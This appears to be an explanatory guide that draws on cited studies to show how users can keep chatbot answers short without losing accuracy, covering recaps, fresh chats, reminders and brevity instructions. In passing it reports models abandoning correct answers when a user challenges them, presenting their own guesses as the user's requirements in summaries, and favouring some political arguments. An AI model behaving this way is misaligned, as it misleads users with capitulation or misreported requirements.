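Details like these help most when they come in the first message. Models that received their instructions in pieces wrote longer programs and solved fewer tasks. Laban and Hayashi tested whether users could fix this by repeating the instructions. In RECAP, the user gives one piece per message, then repeats all of them in a final message. In SNOWBALL, every message repeats all the earlier pieces and adds a new one. The table gives scores out of 100 on four kinds of task: programs, database queries, commands that call other software, and maths problems.

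| How the user gives the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| RECAP | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| SNOWBALL | 61.8 | 65.3 |

RECAP recovered 44% of what GPT-4o mini had lost compared with the original wording, and 52% of what GPT-4o had lost. SNOWBALL recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. Laban and Hayashi consider RECAP unrealistic as an automatic method because software can't know in advance which message will be the last. But a person can repeat the requirements whenever the answers start to go wrong.

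These scores measure task success, so they don't show that repeating the requirements makes answers shorter. Repeating them might do so indirectly, by leaving the model fewer missing details to guess.

In a smaller test with 31 instructions, both models became much less reliable when each instruction was split across just two messages, and splitting it further made little additional difference. People often don't know all their requirements at the start, but they can use one chat to work them out, then put the complete list into a new one.

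### Start a new chat with a short summary

The same table suggests that starting a new chat works better than recapping in the old one. The last message in RECAP contains much the same list as the single message in the second row, but GPT-4o scored 76.6 when the list followed a long conversation and 90.9 when it came first. This is most likely because the failed attempts were still in the context, where the model could build on them.

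A new chat should also help with length, since replacing earlier answers with one-sentence summaries shortened responses by about 25%.

Laban and Hayashi suggest asking the model, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far," and taking the result to a new conversation. The user should check this summary first, because the model may present one of its own guesses as a requirement. The summary should keep the requirements and decisions but leave out the explanations. For someone planning a trip, that might mean keeping the dates, the budget and the hotel already booked, but not the reasons for choosing the hotel.

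### Repeat the limit when it slips

If starting a new chat would lose too much context, the user can restate the limit in the old one. *Drift No More?* gives an example from the rewriting task mentioned earlier, in which models had to write three bullet points in a formal tone, totaling 100–130 words. Later messages made this harder by asking for a more conversational style and then for a personal anecdote. The small Llama model wrote 118 words on the first turn, 170 on the second and 160 on the third. After the researchers restated the rules, it wrote 125.

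This is a single example, and the answers printed in the paper are much shorter than the word counts given for them, so it is weak evidence. The paper's larger experiments support reminders in general. In simulated conversations with a shop or an airline, the researchers reminded the model playing the customer of its goal on the fourth and seventh turns. An AI judge rated from 1 to 5 how well the model's messages fitted its goal and character. The average scores of three models rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. However, some models drifted again after a reminder, and these experiments didn't measure length.

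A reminder of the length limit should help because it puts the limit close to the next answer, even if the original instruction has dropped out of the context. Repeating the number, as in "under 100 words again, please", is probably better than saying only that the last answer was too long.

### Ask for a revision, not an addition

A request such as "add a section on costs" gives the model no reason to remove anything. Requests like this made the proposals in Kruthof's experiment longer. The user can instead set a limit for the whole text: "Work in the costs, cut whatever matters least, and keep the whole plan under 200 words."

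GPT-4.1 did much the same in the rewriting task, staying within the word limit even when later turns added requests. Users still have reason to compare the new version with the old one, because the model may remove a requirement to meet the limit.

A user who wants a small change to a long document can ask for only the changed paragraph, so the model doesn't have to repeat the rest.

### Save the preference

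A standing instruction saves the user from repeating the limit in every chat. It is in the context before the first answer, when the chat has no long answers for the model to imitate. But it also affects unrelated requests. "Always answer in under 50 words" suits questions about git but would make a cover letter too short.

A better instruction includes exceptions: "Answer simple questions in under 60 words. Write more when I ask for a document or a full explanation. Always include warnings about losing data or money. Don't end with an offer of more help." The last sentence deals with closing offers, which a word limit alone might not remove.

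Models don't always follow standing instructions. Kruthof's proposals grew despite an instruction to keep things simple. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which abandoned 7.9% of its correct answers when a user challenged them. With a standing instruction not to change an answer without a reason, it still abandoned 7.3%, which isn't a meaningful difference. A word limit is easier to follow than a rule like this, so the result may not apply to length.

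Software developers have other controls. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a verbosity setting to its developer interface, with low, medium and high levels. The setting shifts the general level of detail, so a developer who needs a particular length still has to ask for it. Developers can also cap the number of output tokens, but the cap cuts the text off at the limit, even in the middle of a sentence, and doesn't make the model write more concisely.

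### Rate padded answers down

Giving a thumbs-down is the least likely of these methods to help the person who uses it, because it can't shorten the next answer and a single rating has little effect on later models. If the product allows comments, users can at least tell the company what was wrong by writing something like "correct but far too long."

### What a shorter answer leaves out

Shorter answers take less time to read and less energy to produce. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues tested 12 models and found that the models often wrote substantially more than necessary. But a length limit can remove content the user would have wanted.

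Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured this loss using a list of 243 arguments that a professional debater had written on their 28 questions for an earlier project. They used an AI model to check which arguments each answer included, and its judgements agreed closely with those of two human readers. Answers of up to 100 words included about 29% of the listed arguments on average, while answers of 300–500 words included about 46%. The longer answers had at least three times as many words but only about 1.6 times as many arguments, so the shorter answers would suit many readers better.

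But only 13–22% of the arguments, depending on the model, appeared in most answers at every limit from 50 to 200 words. All eight models prioritized socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments over the opposing ones, although Grok 4's economic lean was slight. Longer answers also gave more space to the favored sides, so the word limit didn't create the bias.

A user who wants a short answer to a contested question can ask for the strongest argument on each side. Unlike a word limit alone, this gives the model a way to choose what to include.

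### When brevity improves accuracy

The most striking result in favour of short answers comes from *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026). Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 questions from five standard tests and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim then gave these 115 questions to three small and four large models, with and without instructions to be brief. These instructions asked for maths solutions in under 50 words, showing only the essential steps, and for multiple-choice answers as a letter with one sentence of explanation.

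With these instructions, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. Their median answer shrank from 197 tokens to 78. The small models' accuracy fell slightly, from 84.4% to 81.3%. Hakim suggests that large models elaborate too much on simple questions, which introduces errors.

This result comes from four models released in 2023 and 2024, not all 31, and covers only the 7.7% of questions where large models had done unusually badly. Hakim chose the questions for that reason, so almost any change to the instructions might have improved the results somewhat. A model may fail a question because of unlucky wording and get it right when the wording changes. Hakim also notes that these four models had done worse on the selected questions than large models in general, so the effect on other large models is probably smaller.

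The brief multiple-choice prompt also asked for a letter, while the ordinary one only gave the question followed by the word "Answer". A program looked for the model's choice and marked the answer wrong if it couldn't find one, so asking for a letter may have made correct answers easier to recognise. Hakim checked 200 responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, so this probably explains only part of the gain.

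Brevity didn't help equally on every kind of question. On the maths problems, the large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead. On questions about a written passage, they remained about 24 points behind. Hakim suggests that these questions require a model to combine information from several sentences, so writing out an explanation helps it answer.

When Hakim asked for the answer alone, the large models scored 61.7%, about five points lower than with brief explanations. The experiment therefore supports asking for a short explanation on simple questions, but it doesn't show that shorter is always better.

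### When a model needs more room

Lee's main experiment shows how a length limit can make answers worse. Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions. A simulated user responded to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then reply in up to 96 or 1,024 tokens before giving its final answer.

Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers when it had 96 tokens to reply and 43.2% when it had 1,024. With the higher limit, it also abandoned more of its correct answers, 13.6% compared with 8.4%.

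The overall effect depends on how many answers were right before the challenge:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × correction rate) − (share right × abandonment rate)

About 66% of Qwen3-4B's first answers were right. With long replies, the net gain is 5.7 percentage points (0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6). The same calculation for short replies gives a loss of about 1.3 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The larger Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, gaining 3.8 points with long replies and losing 2.6 with short ones.

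By the same formula, a challenge can lower accuracy even when replies are long, because a model that is usually right has more right answers to abandon than wrong ones to correct. On one set of science questions, OLMo-2 7B was right 76.6% of the time at first, and its accuracy fell by an estimated 1.2 points after the challenge, though this too could be chance.

The software in this experiment produced short replies by cutting the model off after 96 tokens and then making it choose an answer, so these replies were not concise answers. Even with a limit of 256 tokens, 83% of Qwen3-4B's replies were unfinished. The Qwen models also had their separate reasoning mode turned off, so they could work through the problem only in the visible reply.

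Lee's results are therefore evidence against cutting off a model's reasoning, but not against asking for a short final answer. They are consistent with Hakim's results, because Hakim's brief instructions left room for the essential steps. Lee tested only models with up to 8 billion weights, and larger models may need less text to correct themselves.

### Limit the answer but leave room for reasoning

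A model needs enough length to reason through tasks such as doing a calculation, finding the cause of a bug or comparing two contracts. If the user only wants a fact or a command that the model can reliably give, a very short answer usually leaves out nothing except possibly a warning.

When a model reasons before it replies, the user can leave reasoning on and limit only the final answer with a prompt such as "Take as long as you need to work this out, then answer in under 80 words." The user may wait longer but won't have more to read.

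If the model has no separate reasoning step, the user can ask it to show its working first and end with a one-sentence conclusion. Working written after the conclusion can't improve it, and may only justify a mistake. A user who doesn't want to read the working can skip to the last line.

If a token cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, reasoning about a hard question may use up all the tokens before the answer begins. Developers can reduce this risk by putting the word limit in the instructions and setting the token cap well above it.

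The same applies when a user doubts an answer. "Are you sure? Yes or no" leaves a model without separate reasoning no room to find its mistake. It is better to drop the length limit for one turn, ask the model to check each step, and then ask for the result in a sentence. The steps are a better guide than the tone of the reply. When OLMo-2 7B gave long replies to general-knowledge questions, it opened 80% of its responses to the challenge by conceding to the user but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the first one was wrong. Qwen3-4B changed its answer 11.3% of the time even when it had been right and at least 90% confident.
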